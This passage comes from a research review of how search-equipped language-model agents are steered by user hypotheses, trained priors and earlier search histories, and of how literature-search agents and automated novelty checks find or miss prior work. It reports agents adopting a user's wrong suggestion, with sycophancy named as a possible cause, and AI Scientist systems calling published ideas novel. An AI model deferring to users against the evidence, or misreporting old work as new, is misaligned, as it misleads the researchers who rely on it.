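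Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran that reverse experiment, which is close to what is needed to test the weak form of the claim. They tested 10 models in 1,000 small synthetic worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, so that a model could not answer from memory.

In one of these worlds, the question is who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents written as firsthand records from the time support the right author, while three later ones support somebody else. The agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three documents with short extracts, or open a document to read it in full. It can take eight of these actions before it must answer. In the main comparison, the user either just asks the question or also says they believe somebody wrote the tables, naming the wrong author, but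 are not sure and want the agent to check.

This one remark cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42.0 percentage points but had no detected effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives results for nine models. Xiao and Yu left out the tenth, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were empty. "Counter-evidence" means a document that supports the right author. The arrows go from runs without a hypothesis to runs with the wrong one.

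| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Runs in which a search returned counter-evidence | Runs in which the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
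| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% |

The models failed at different steps, which correspond roughly to the query, opening and use terms of the probability model. The two GPT-5.6 models failed early, at the query step. The share of Sol's queries that contained the wrong author's name rose from 15% to 68%, and its searches then mostly returned documents supporting that author. Sol never adopted the wrong author in the 66 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one, so the evidence was persuasive enough when Sol found it.

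In runs with the wrong hypothesis, Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it almost as often as they did without that hypothesis, but still made more mistakes. MiniMax opened a document for the right author in 135 runs with the wrong hypothesis, and still gave the wrong author in 45% of them.

A different starting hypothesis led Luna and Sol to different records, which supports the weak form. It made almost no difference for the three Claude models in the last rows, so the effect evidently depends on the model. A newer or larger model is not necessarily immune, since Sol is the more capable of the two GPT-5.6 models and lost about as much as Luna.

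The search tool may have made the effect larger. Keyword search tends to rank documents higher if they contain the words in the query, so including the wrong author's name favours documents that mention that name. Xiao and Yu point out that they therefore cannot tell whether Sol preferred confirming evidence or just typed the name the user had given it. An embedding retriever might favour those documents less, because all six documents are about who wrote the same tables.

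A more basic limit is that the hypothesis came from a user, not from training. The agent may have deferred to the user, and Xiao and Yu accept trust and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) as possible explanations. A correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain was large and consistent enough to count as a detected effect.

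This is only limited evidence that agents' own hypotheses are fairly harmless. No model had been trained on anything about the invented Tannerholt Meridian Tables, so its own hypothesis had little to support it. A belief that thousands of training documents support could be far harder to give up, and an experiment with invented facts cannot measure this.

### Histories of failed work

Evidence can also keep an agent searching in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier search steps that led to a dead end. One question was which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. The productive route goes through a delegation to the trials, because the delegation's leader was the curator. The earlier searches had focused on the organising committee instead. The agent then had 12 more actions, and it counted as changing strategy if at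 least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

A long history might distract an agent whatever it contains, so Xiao and Yu compared the dead-end history with a neutral one of the same structure and nearly the same length. Claude Opus 5 changed strategy in every run with the neutral history and in 85% of runs with the dead-end history. For Qwen3-Next, the rate fell from 87% to 23.5%. Six other models showed drops of between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none. Describing the failed work as the agent's own rather than somebody else's made no detectable difference, so the effect seems to come from what the history contains and not from attachment to one's own work.

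An agent in this position might score well on term adoption, since its queries could reuse names from the dead-end documents. It would be following the evidence but moving further from the answer, so a high adoption rate is not always a good sign.

In a more natural version of the test, which Xiao and Yu treat as exploratory, the agents did the failing searches themselves. The search tool steered the first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. Many agents stopped before making a sixth search. Qwen3-Next made one in only 12.5% of runs, while Opus 5 made one in 99.5% and changed strategy in 85.4% of those. Stopping too soon can therefore hide a record, as repetition can.

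The DeepResearchGym logs may show agents getting stuck in their searches. In sessions that sought simple facts, near-repeated queries rose to 42.68% of steps by the ninth step. Near-repeats in general returned mostly the same documents, with an overlap of about 78%. Agents broadened their queries in only about 9% of steps, though an agent with too narrow an idea of where to look would often need to. But as Ning and colleagues note, the logs don't show whether an agent is stuck or checking its answer.

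The order of the first results can also affect an agent's answer. Xiao and Yu showed agents the same three documents on the first page but swapped the positions of the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer. Agents gave the wrong answer more often when its document came first, by 7.6 to 66.0 points in the nine models with a reliable result. Each agent had only three actions, so it had little chance to look further. When the prompt supplied all the relevant documents in full and agents did no searching, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next. The two conditions differ in several ways, but the results suggest that agents are more sensitive to what they see first when they have to choose what to read.

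### Two instructions that might help

Xiao and Yu then tried two remedies on six of the models that had received the wrong hypothesis. In one, they instructed the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the other, they instructed it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with runs that had the same wrong hypothesis and no added instruction.

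| Model | Search for evidence against the hypothesis | Read a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The first instruction worked better than the second for every model that improved. It recovered nearly all of the 42 points that Sol had lost, and Sol's searches returned counter-evidence in an additional 39.5% of all runs. This makes sense because Sol's problem lay in its queries. The second instruction helps such a model less because it covers only candidates the agent has already seen, and a search for the wrong author may never return the right one.

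GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points although it opened counter-evidence barely more often, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence in 7.0% more of the runs but became less accurate. Opening more sources does not help a model that misjudges them, and a developer who tracked only the number of opposing sources opened would have counted this result as a success. Xiao and Yu present these results as exploratory and do not offer a rule for matching the instruction to the failure.

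To follow either instruction, an agent also needs a question and at least one candidate answer. In all these experiments somebody supplied the question, and in the DeepResearchGym logs each search already expresses one. The studies therefore test how agents search when they already have a question. Sol could recover because it could turn "find evidence against this author" into a query. A Raynaud's specialist who followed the same advice in 1985 would have looked for evidence against the existing explanations of the disease, and would probably have missed the fish oil articles because they were not evidence against any of those explanations.

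## Which papers literature-search agents find and miss

When a question has one answer, as on BrowseComp, an agent can guess the answer and check it. In a literature search, the agent has to find a set of papers, often dozens, and it cannot tell how many it has missed. Its trained beliefs may then determine which part of the literature it collects, even if every paper on its list is relevant.

### From a topic to a list of papers

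*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search loop. The agent gets a research topic and two tools. One searches a large database of papers, and the other fetches the references of a paper the agent has already found, along with the papers that cite it. After each round, a program scores the new papers for relevance and adds them to a pool, which the model looks at to choose its next steps. The search ends when the model stops or runs out of rounds. In many other systems, the model also screens the titles and abstracts.

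An agent's trained beliefs first affect its search through the queries it writes. *Deep Research: A Systematic Survey* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) distinguishes parallel planning, where the agent writes all its sub-queries in one pass, from sequential planning, where later queries depend on earlier results. Parallel planning is faster, but every query comes from the user's words and what the model learned in training, so nothing the agent reads can correct a wrong choice of field. Trained beliefs also influence how the agent screens results and can affect whose references it thinks are worth following. When deciding whether to stop, the agent has little evidence beyond repeated results and its own impression of how large the literature is.

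### What models cite from memory

The simplest way to see a model's prior about a literature is to ask it for references without a search engine. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025, first posted in May 2024), using papers from four machine-learning conferences. They hid what each in-text citation referred to and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference. Its suggestions resembled the human choices but favoured highly cited work more strongly, and this difference remained after they controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

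*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025) is a much larger follow-up that covers most academic fields. Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 journal papers and asked for as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in all. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, roughly 90% were in the top 10% by citations for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

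A model might remember famous papers more accurately, which would make its real suggestions the famous ones. To account for this, Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions with an equal number of the most cited references in each paper's own list, and the gap in citations remained.

Newer models also favour highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields where the median paper has between 50 and 100 citations. The median for the references it could confirm ranged from 359 citations, for Kimi K2.5, to 1,132, for GPT-5-nano. The two models with the lowest medians also made up references most often. Models may therefore invent fewer papers partly because they cite famous ones, though ten models are too few to establish that. Models citing from memory also favour older work in some fields. All the medical references GPT-4o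 supplied in *MedCite* (2025) dated from before 2018.

Still, GPT-4o's suggestions were about as close in meaning to the paper as the human references were, and they contained fewer self-citations. Human reference lists are not a neutral standard for comparison. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, found that 5.1% of human references shared an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2% of the papers their best ranking methods chose. A language model judged only 51% of the human references to be at least moderately relevant, though some of the rest were defensible, such as those crediting a piece of software.

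### Whether the tilt survives a search

Algaba and colleagues excluded search from their follow-up because they wanted to measure what the weights contain. They expected systems that rely on external databases to mostly reproduce the effects of existing academic search tools. A direct test would be to give the same model the same topics with and without search, and compare the citation counts of the papers it returns with those of the relevant papers it misses. The evidence from 2026 is less direct than that.

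Some evidence suggests that agents still favour popular papers. Pan and colleagues observed that when a topic names a well-known image dataset such as CIFAR-10, agents drift towards popular benchmark papers and away from papers that test the requested method on that dataset. They present this as an example of a failure and do not report how often it happens.

Developers can also build a preference for famous papers into the search step. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing papers for a model that generates research ideas. One method, taken from an existing system named ResearchAgent, prioritises highly cited papers on the topic. An agent with this rule would favour famous work even if its model had no such preference. They also found that the first of eight papers shown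 to a model accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the papers' total influence on its ideas, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Ranking famous papers first could therefore increase their influence as well as their chance of being retrieved.

Favoring highly cited papers is probably a mistake if the aim is recall. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested adding citation counts to a similarity ranking used to recover the references of review papers. Recall generally fell, whatever weight the counts had. Among papers on the same subject, the most cited were evidently not much more likely to appear in the reviews.

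Following citations may bring back some of the tilt, because a paper with thousands of citations is one step away from thousands of possible starting points. Checking a finished report would not reveal the problem. As Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, correct citations do not show that the search gave a representative view of the available documents.

### Boolean queries for systematic reviews

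A systematic review tries to find every study on a narrow question, often a medical one. The reviewers search with a Boolean query, which joins terms with OR and AND, and they publish it so that others can repeat the search. A review of fish oil for Raynaud's disease might use this:

(raynaud OR "digital vasospasm") AND ("fish oil" OR "omega-3" OR eicosapentaenoic)

A Boolean search returns exactly the records that match the query. If a trial's record mentions only "marine lipids" and the query omits that term, the reviewers miss the trial, and no ranking method can recover it. The recall of a Boolean query therefore measures quite directly how well its writer knows the field's vocabulary.

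Precision, the share of returned records that are relevant, also matters because someone has to screen every record. Suppose 40 relevant studies exist. A broad query that returns 2,000 records, including 36 of the studies, has 90% recall and 1.8% precision. A narrow query that returns 200 records, including 20 of the studies, has 50% recall and 10% precision. It requires a tenth of the screening but misses half the relevant studies.

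Reviewers usually employ specialised librarians to write Boolean queries, and *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) notes that they can spend weeks on one. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT at writing and refining such queries. A 2024 reproduction with newer versions of ChatGPT and open models such as Mistral reported significantly lower recall. The 2025 paper examines whether differences in procedure matter, including restrictions on the model's output format, which earlier research suggested could make its answers worse. If recall depends on details like these, a single model-written query is a risky replacement for a librarian's. But all of these models are now old, and an agent that reads its results and revises the query might do better.

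Systematic reviews come closest to a search problem with a complete answer key, but the key consists mainly of studies that the reviewers' own search and screening found. It will often omit studies that the librarian's query missed. A model gets no credit for finding those studies, which biases a comparison between the two in the librarian's favour.

### How much current agents find

Paper-finding benchmarks differ in how much the query reveals about the target paper. LitSearch has 597 queries, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *ScholarCatalyst* that authors wrote 246 of them to retrieve their own papers. These queries describe papers their writers already had in mind. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of research tasks from the Allen Institute for AI, includes difficult search requests, and language models grade the agent's results.

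*ScholarQuest* has 1,111 queries on computer science topics, each with 5 to 200 correct papers. The table shows average recall for three agents built for paper search and two simpler methods.

| System | Top 25 results | Top 100 results | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 6.2% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| One embedding search | 10.3% | 20.6% | 29.3% |
| SPAR | 19.7% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| PaSa | 20.2% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
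| PaperScout | 21.4% | 31.2% | 35.2% |

The agents roughly doubled recall in the first 25 results. Over the whole list, however, SPAR found slightly less than a single embedding search and PaSa slightly more. Much of the improvement from these two agents therefore comes from ranking higher the papers that one query could already find. True recall is probably lower for every system, because Pan and colleagues built the answer sets from searches and citation links, and the recall figures leave out any relevant papers they missed.

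They also ran general-purpose models in their shared loop on 100 queries that researchers had reviewed more carefully. The program scored relevance, so the models differed only in what they searched for, whose citations they followed and when they stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol found 64.8% of the correct papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.5%. Sol made about twice as many tool calls (64 against 32), and each of its searches found an average of 17 new papers, compared with 7 for Gemini. Sol wrote queries of about three words and tried several different keywords, while Gemini's averaged five words.

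Two models with the same tools and database found very different shares of the literature, which supports the weak form of the claim. But Sol searched more, so the difference may come more from search habits than from knowledge of the topics.

Sol's recall also varied with the type of request. It was 81.7% for topics that named a task, dataset or experimental setting, but 40.5% for topics with explicit limits on what to include. One request was essentially for papers on remote but not local replication. PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout all treated the excluded term as a keyword, and none found any of the eight correct papers.

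Following citations can reach papers that share no vocabulary with the query. Sahu and colleagues tested how well a search system could recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers from June 2025. Keyword searches alone never found much more than 15% of the references, even with about 100,000 candidates. When the system also followed the bibliographies of the papers it found, it recovered over 80% within 10,000 candidates. Few people would read that many papers, and in the best ranking, the first 100 contained 22.2% of the references and the first 1,000 contained 51.9%, with a precision of 1.9%. The system also started from the full text of each paper, which usually discusses much of the work it cites, so it had much more information than an agent given only a topic.

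An agent that follows citation links depends less on its queries, but it still needs a starting paper in the right part of the literature. The articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's disease that Swanson connected did not cite each other, so following citations would probably not have linked them.

### Papers that supply a missing idea

Kim and colleagues designed *ScholarCatalyst* to test a harder kind of search. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, 207 of their completed projects. Each query describes what was known and what was still open when the project began, without revealing the solution. The system has to find the papers the researchers named among about 191,000 that existed at the time.

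Plain embedding search with the best retriever put 48% of the credited papers in its top 20. An agent using GPT-4.1 and an embedding search tool found 42%. Kim and colleagues write that the agent uses the same retriever, but their set-up description lists a different one, Gemini Embedding 2, which finds about 44% when used alone. The fair comparison is therefore 42% against about 44%, a smaller gap, though the agent's extra searches still did not improve on plain search.

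Most of the credited papers that the GPT-4.1 agent missed never came up in its search. The search turned up only 46% of the credited papers, so even perfect screening could have added little. Letting the agent read beyond the abstracts changed recall by at most four percentage points.

Rewriting the query did not solve the problem. Having GPT-4.1 expand the question or split it into several queries changed recall by −5 to +4 points. Searching with hypothetical abstracts written by the model, as in HyDE, lowered recall by 17 to 22 points. To write the abstracts, the model had to guess at a solution, and a wrong guess probably made the search return the wrong papers.

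More information about the solution helped. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 39% of the credited papers for the projects' central questions, and 50% when it could also see the finished paper's title and abstract. With the title and abstract but no search tools, it found only 31%, so it was not just remembering the references. Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is knowing what to search for.

The retriever is also partly responsible, because the credited papers were no more similar to the question than related papers the authors had rejected. As in the fish oil case, an agent would already need to know part of the missing idea to write a query that resembles the useful paper.

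The labels are less certain than those of a factual benchmark because the authors made them in hindsight. In a small comparison on one paper, coauthors recovered only 43% to 60% of the first author's choices, so a system that found half of the credited papers might be closer to a reasonable standard than its score suggests.

### Searching for what the model already knows

*PaperSearchQA* (2026) shows in more detail how trained knowledge enters individual searches. It trained small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching 16 million biomedical abstracts. The training rewarded only a correct final answer, so the models could develop their own ways of searching. Three patterns stood out in the search traces.

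The most common way to form a query was to extract keywords from the question. When asked which type of algae can cause mastitis in cattle, one model listed the main parts of the question, searched for "algae causing mastitis in cattle" and answered "Prototheca". Such queries rely mostly on the user's words.

In other runs, the model reasoned before it searched. For a question about where in the body the first signs of HIV infection can appear, it went through the symptoms it knew, decided they were too general, and then searched for more specific information. The researchers note that such reasoning may still affect the answer after the search.

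In the third pattern, the search was a check on an existing answer. One model's initial answer to a question about brain regions was the hypothalamus, and it wrote that it would verify this. Its query began with the question's own words rather than its guess. That may be a safer way to check than Sol's searches for the wrong author's name, because the search could still return a different answer.

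With more training, the models extracted keywords much more often and their behaviour became less varied, probably because all the training questions were of the same type. The models also tended to answer as soon as they had seen the documents. That works when one abstract contains the answer, but it gives an agent little practice in changing its next query based on what it reads.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 51.0% of the test questions correctly, against 29.7% when it reasoned without search. It did worse on the roughly half of the questions that the researchers had rephrased to avoid the source abstract's vocabulary, with 44.9% accuracy against 57.2% on the rest. Embedding search did not solve this problem, as its results were within two points of those from keyword search. The rephrased questions may still have contained enough technical terms for keyword search to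 work, or the embedding model may have handled those terms badly.

### Broad knowledge and a specialist's vocabulary

A trained prior could also be an advantage. A specialist knows one field's terms, whereas a model trained on text from every field may be able to search for a method under the different names that statisticians, engineers and biologists give it. Researchers have used GPT-5 in this way to find published solutions to mathematics problems that seemed open. In *ScholarCatalyst*, 49.5% of the credited papers came from outside the project's own subject area, which suggests that such breadth is needed.

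The model's weights can also make a large difference on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues gave some agents only grep, a tool that finds exact strings of text, to search titles and abstracts. For the projects' central questions, GPT-4.1 placed 6% of the credited papers in its top 20 with this tool, and Claude Fable 5.1 placed 52%. An agent using grep has to guess words that appear in a title or abstract, and Fable evidently did so far more often. Embedding search closed most of the gap, with GPT-4.1 placing 37% and Fable 51%.

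Fable may have succeeded because it remembered which works these papers used. Its training data runs to June 2026, so it may have seen the finished papers and their reference lists. If so, we could infer little from its success about how it would search for a new project. Kim and colleagues therefore treat its scores only as a point of comparison.

*PaperSearchQA* gives some evidence against the reply. Search raised average accuracy by 20.2 points for the smaller model and 21.4 for the larger one, compared with reasoning alone. The larger model was better overall, but the paper attributes this mainly to what the model remembered, not to better queries. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, so the result may not extend to an agent like Sol.

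A model can also fail to use a term it has learned. GPT-4.1 was free to rewrite the *ScholarCatalyst* questions as it chose, but its breadth did not lead it to more of the credited papers. And if a model's recall of a literature resembles the references it produces, it is strongest on famous work, while a specialist may know a paper that only a dozen people have cited. The argument that a model's breadth helps it search is most convincing where a well-known method has different names in different fields. It is much weaker for recent or little-cited papers, which the model may barely have encountered in training.

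## Why automated novelty checks miss or misjudge earlier work

A novelty check that misses an earlier paper can wrongly call an idea new, because it treats the absence of a match as evidence of novelty. A check can also reject an idea that nobody has published, perhaps because an older paper on the same topic looks too similar. Tests from early 2025 mostly found checks that let old ideas through. An audit from October 2026 ran several of the same checks with a newer model and found that some of them reject new ideas almost as readily as old ones.

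### The check in Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that would take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The user supplies a research direction, working code for a simple experiment and some seed ideas. A language model then proposes more ideas, and each one has to pass a novelty check before the system runs any experiments. Beel, Kan and Baumgart describe the check in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), and it works like this:

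1. The model receives the idea as a title and a short description of an experiment, together with the user's task description and code.
2. It writes a query for Semantic Scholar.
3. Semantic Scholar returns up to ten papers, with their abstracts, authors, venues, years and citation counts.
4. The model compares the idea with these papers. It then either announces a verdict or goes back to the second step, for up to ten rounds.

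An idea passes if the model labels it novel, which it normally does when it has found no close match. If there is still no verdict after ten rounds, the idea gets a default label. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) gives this default as "novel" in one place and "not novel" in another. The audit by Liu and colleagues supports "not novel".

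Two transcripts in the paper by Shahid and colleagues show examples of the queries. In the first, the idea was a tool that would help learners discover new teachers by describing each teacher's materials and style. The model started discussing programs that predict text one character at a time and wrote the query "Character-level language models", apparently because it had confused the idea with the code that came with it. In the second, the idea was a "Co-Creative Interaction Framework" for people who evaluate language models. The model wrote that it needed a more targeted search, but in the same response it declared the idea novel and proposed the query "Co-creative interaction framework LLM evaluation".

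Experts also judged both ideas novel, and every check in this comparison received the same ten papers, so the queries caused no errors here. But the second query is little more than the idea's name, so a live keyword search using it could easily miss a paper that described the same framework under another name.

### Why an empty search is weak evidence

In this check, one model generates the idea, names it, chooses the search terms and decides whether a paper matches. If the model partly reproduces a published method but not its name, it makes up a new name and searches for that. Something like this may have happened with the proposal that called a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". A second person checking the proposal would bring their own vocabulary, but the model searches with the same vocabulary it used to describe the idea. An empty result is then little evidence that the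 idea is new, just as 40 queries built on one wrong belief add little evidence. Mathematicians have had the same trouble with AI-written proofs that somebody later matched to older papers.

A check like this also changes which old ideas are left. Suppose a system generates 100 ideas, 30 of which repeat published work. Fifteen of the 30 use the field's usual terms, and the check finds the source for 14 of them. The other 15 use the model's own terms, and the check finds the source for only three. Of the 83 ideas that pass, 13 are old, so the check has improved the share of old ideas from 30% to 16%. But 12 of those 13 are worded unusually, and running the same kind of search again would catch few of them.

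Some systems send a rejected idea back to the model for another attempt. CoI-Agent returns the matching paper and a summary of it. SciMON has the model rewrite an idea until its similarity to earlier ideas falls below a threshold, but a model can get below such a threshold by changing either the substance of the idea or only the wording. Liu and colleagues tried a loop of this kind on 40 ideas, but their check rejected only three first attempts and CoI-Agent's check rejected only one, which is too few to show what repeated rejection does.

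### Two tests from February 2025

Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with GPT-4o on a topic they knew well, recommender systems that use less energy. They supplied two seed ideas, the system generated ten more, and it classified all 12 as novel. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model in many small steps. Micro-batching, which computes each step from a very small group of examples, was already a known technique. Adaptive learning rates, hybrid matrix factorisation and e-fold cross-validation (a recent way to test a model with fewer training runs) were also known. Some of the 12 may have been new to recommender systems in particular. The novelty check did not pass everything automatically, since it had flagged a few ideas in earlier trials.

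The evaluators attribute the AI Scientist's failed novelty checks to keyword matching without deeper synthesis. Keyword matching can miss earlier work that uses different terms, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the AI Scientist later wrote a paper about e-fold cross-validation, it cited none of the existing work, although that work uses the same distinctive term and is on Semantic Scholar. Either the model never searched for the term or it did not use what the search returned. The test covered 12 ideas in one field, so it shows that such failures happen but gives no good estimate of how often.

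Gupta and Pruthi had 13 experts examine 50 research documents written by language models: 36 new proposals made with the code of Si and colleagues, four exemplars that group had published, and ten papers that Sakana had showcased. The experts assumed each document had a hidden source, as some later automated checks do, and scored it from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers part for part). A score of 4 meant that a significant portion of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores after hearing from them.

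Counting only cases the source authors confirmed, seven of the 50 documents scored 5 and five scored 4, a total of 24%. Including cases where the source authors could not be reached raises the total to 36%. The confirmed cases included three of Sakana's ten papers and two of Si's four exemplars. The novelty check in Si's system removes only about 1% of the proposals it examines.

The experts' instructions may have pushed the scores up. In four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more, and they may also be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's. The experts reviewed no proposals by human researchers, so the 24% can't be compared with a human rate. However, they had limited time and probably missed some sources. Other search tools did no better than the built-in checks. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by embedding, suggested four or five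 related papers for each document with a confirmed score of 4 or 5, but these included the actual source in only one case. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, found none of the sources.

In their controlled experiment with disguised papers, Gupta and Pruthi allowed each model five rounds and 50 papers, half of what Si's check allows, so the full check may succeed somewhat more often than their results with search suggest.

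### What later systems changed

Both tests used models from 2024, and developers have since changed the check in several ways. According to the survey in the audit by Liu and colleagues, the second version of the AI Scientist has no separate novelty check. The model searches while it refines an idea, the results go into a related-work paragraph, and a person picks which idea to run. The search sorts results by citation count, which favours famous papers over an obscure one that may be the true source.

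Google's AI Co-Scientist first discards hypotheses that its model considers already known. It does this without any search, so this step depends entirely on the model's trained beliefs. It then reviews the rest using web search or papers that a scientist provides. DeepScientist's published instructions require the model to compare an idea with at least five of the closest papers. AutoResearchClaw sends up to five queries to three databases and compares keywords, but its verdict is only advice to a human. AI-Researcher turns off its search tools and asks the model to pick the most novel of five ideas.

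Many developers do not report how they check novelty. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) read the papers for 24 systems, including a few for chemistry and materials, and found that only 38% describe any method for verifying novelty. They consider this figure rough because their two coders agreed less often on novelty than on simpler matters such as whether the code was public.

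### The Idea Novelty Checker

Shahid and colleagues designed their Idea Novelty Checker, published in June 2025, to find relevant papers that a keyword query would miss. It collects candidates mainly by searching for keywords and possible paper titles written by a model, and by submitting the whole text of the idea to a search over short passages from papers. An embedding model cuts the candidates to 100. GPT-4o then ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, and keeps ten. Finally, it uses the ten papers and 15 examples labelled by experts to assess whether the idea is novel.

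The new checker agreed with the experts on 81% of 32 test ideas. With the same ten papers, the instructions from Si's check reached 78% with GPT-4o, a difference of one idea, but only 56% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI Scientist's instructions reached 47%. With those instructions, the model came to no conclusion on 18 ideas, which were counted as "not novel", and this may have lowered the figure. The new checker had an advantage because the same two people labelled its examples and the test ideas.

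Shahid and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing some of them and running the rest on 58 ideas that were not new, 45 of which came from published papers. The table shows how many ideas each version classified correctly.

| Version | Judged "not novel", out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 52 |
| Ranking by general relevance instead of by purpose, mechanism and so on | 8 |
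| Embedding filter, no further ranking | 6 |
| Passage search only | 5 |
| Keyword search only | 3 |

Keyword search did worst. On average, only about one of its ten papers was also among the complete system's ten. This is decent evidence that the top ten results of a keyword search are a poor basis for judging novelty.

The comparison is weaker evidence that keyword queries miss the right papers. The second and third versions started from the same candidates as the complete system but found only eight and six of the old ideas. So the decisive papers must often have been among the candidates without reaching the final ten. That may not fully explain the result, because each version's final ten shared about eight papers with the complete system's. Perhaps the other two papers were usually the ones that mattered. The verdict may also be very sensitive to small changes in the model's input,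 since by the paper's definition an idea is new if it differs from every retrieved paper in just one respect. Because the right answer was always "not novel", a program that rejected every idea would have scored 58.

### Disguised papers and ideas the field later published

Liu and colleagues published an audit in October 2026 that tests for both kinds of error. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 95 papers due to appear at a machine-learning conference in 2026 as a new proposal in four ways, which gave 380 disguised proposals. The lightest disguise only changed "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest started from a different theoretical problem, left the method unnamed and removed the specific numbers. Each check received a disguised proposal and a pool of at most 20 papers, once with the source paper in the pool and once without it. A good check should reject the proposal only when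 the source paper is in the pool.

The audit also required ideas that were new at a known date. Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers published in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for ideas with at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and none that the closest earlier papers had established. The audit used 400 of these, with pools of up to 400 earlier papers, and counted every rejection as a false alarm. Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in nearly all the checks. Its training data ends in January 2026, so it could not have remembered the later papers.

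| Check | Disguises rejected, source in pool (of 380) | Disguises rejected, source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
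| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ResearchAgent, AI Scientist v2 and ScholarEval do not normally output a verdict, so Liu and colleagues had to add a rule for rejection. ScholarEval's zeros result from that rule. With the threshold that works best on these data, ScholarEval catches 359 disguises and rejects 29.5% of the later-published ideas. AutoResearchClaw compares words without a language model, and it caught only the lightest kind of disguise.

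The first version of the AI Scientist rejected every disguised proposal, but in 88 cases it did not cite the source paper, so some of its correct verdicts were reached for the wrong reason. Si's check named the source almost every time, but it also rejected 359 of the same proposals when the source was unavailable, so its rejection is very weak evidence that an earlier version exists. The check compares each proposal with five papers, one at a time, and rejects it if any comparison finds a match. If the five comparisons were independent, a 48% chance of a mistaken match in each would produce a false alarm rate of 96%.

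The same two procedures looked far too lenient in early 2025, when one passed all 12 of Beel's ideas and the other removed about 1% of proposals. In the audit, the judge was a newer model, and the pools consisted of papers chosen for their closeness to the idea, whereas a live search might have returned nothing similar. The audit does not show how much each change contributed to the difference. A check's strictness depends at least as much on the model and the papers it receives as on the check's written rules.

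### Judging one claim at a time

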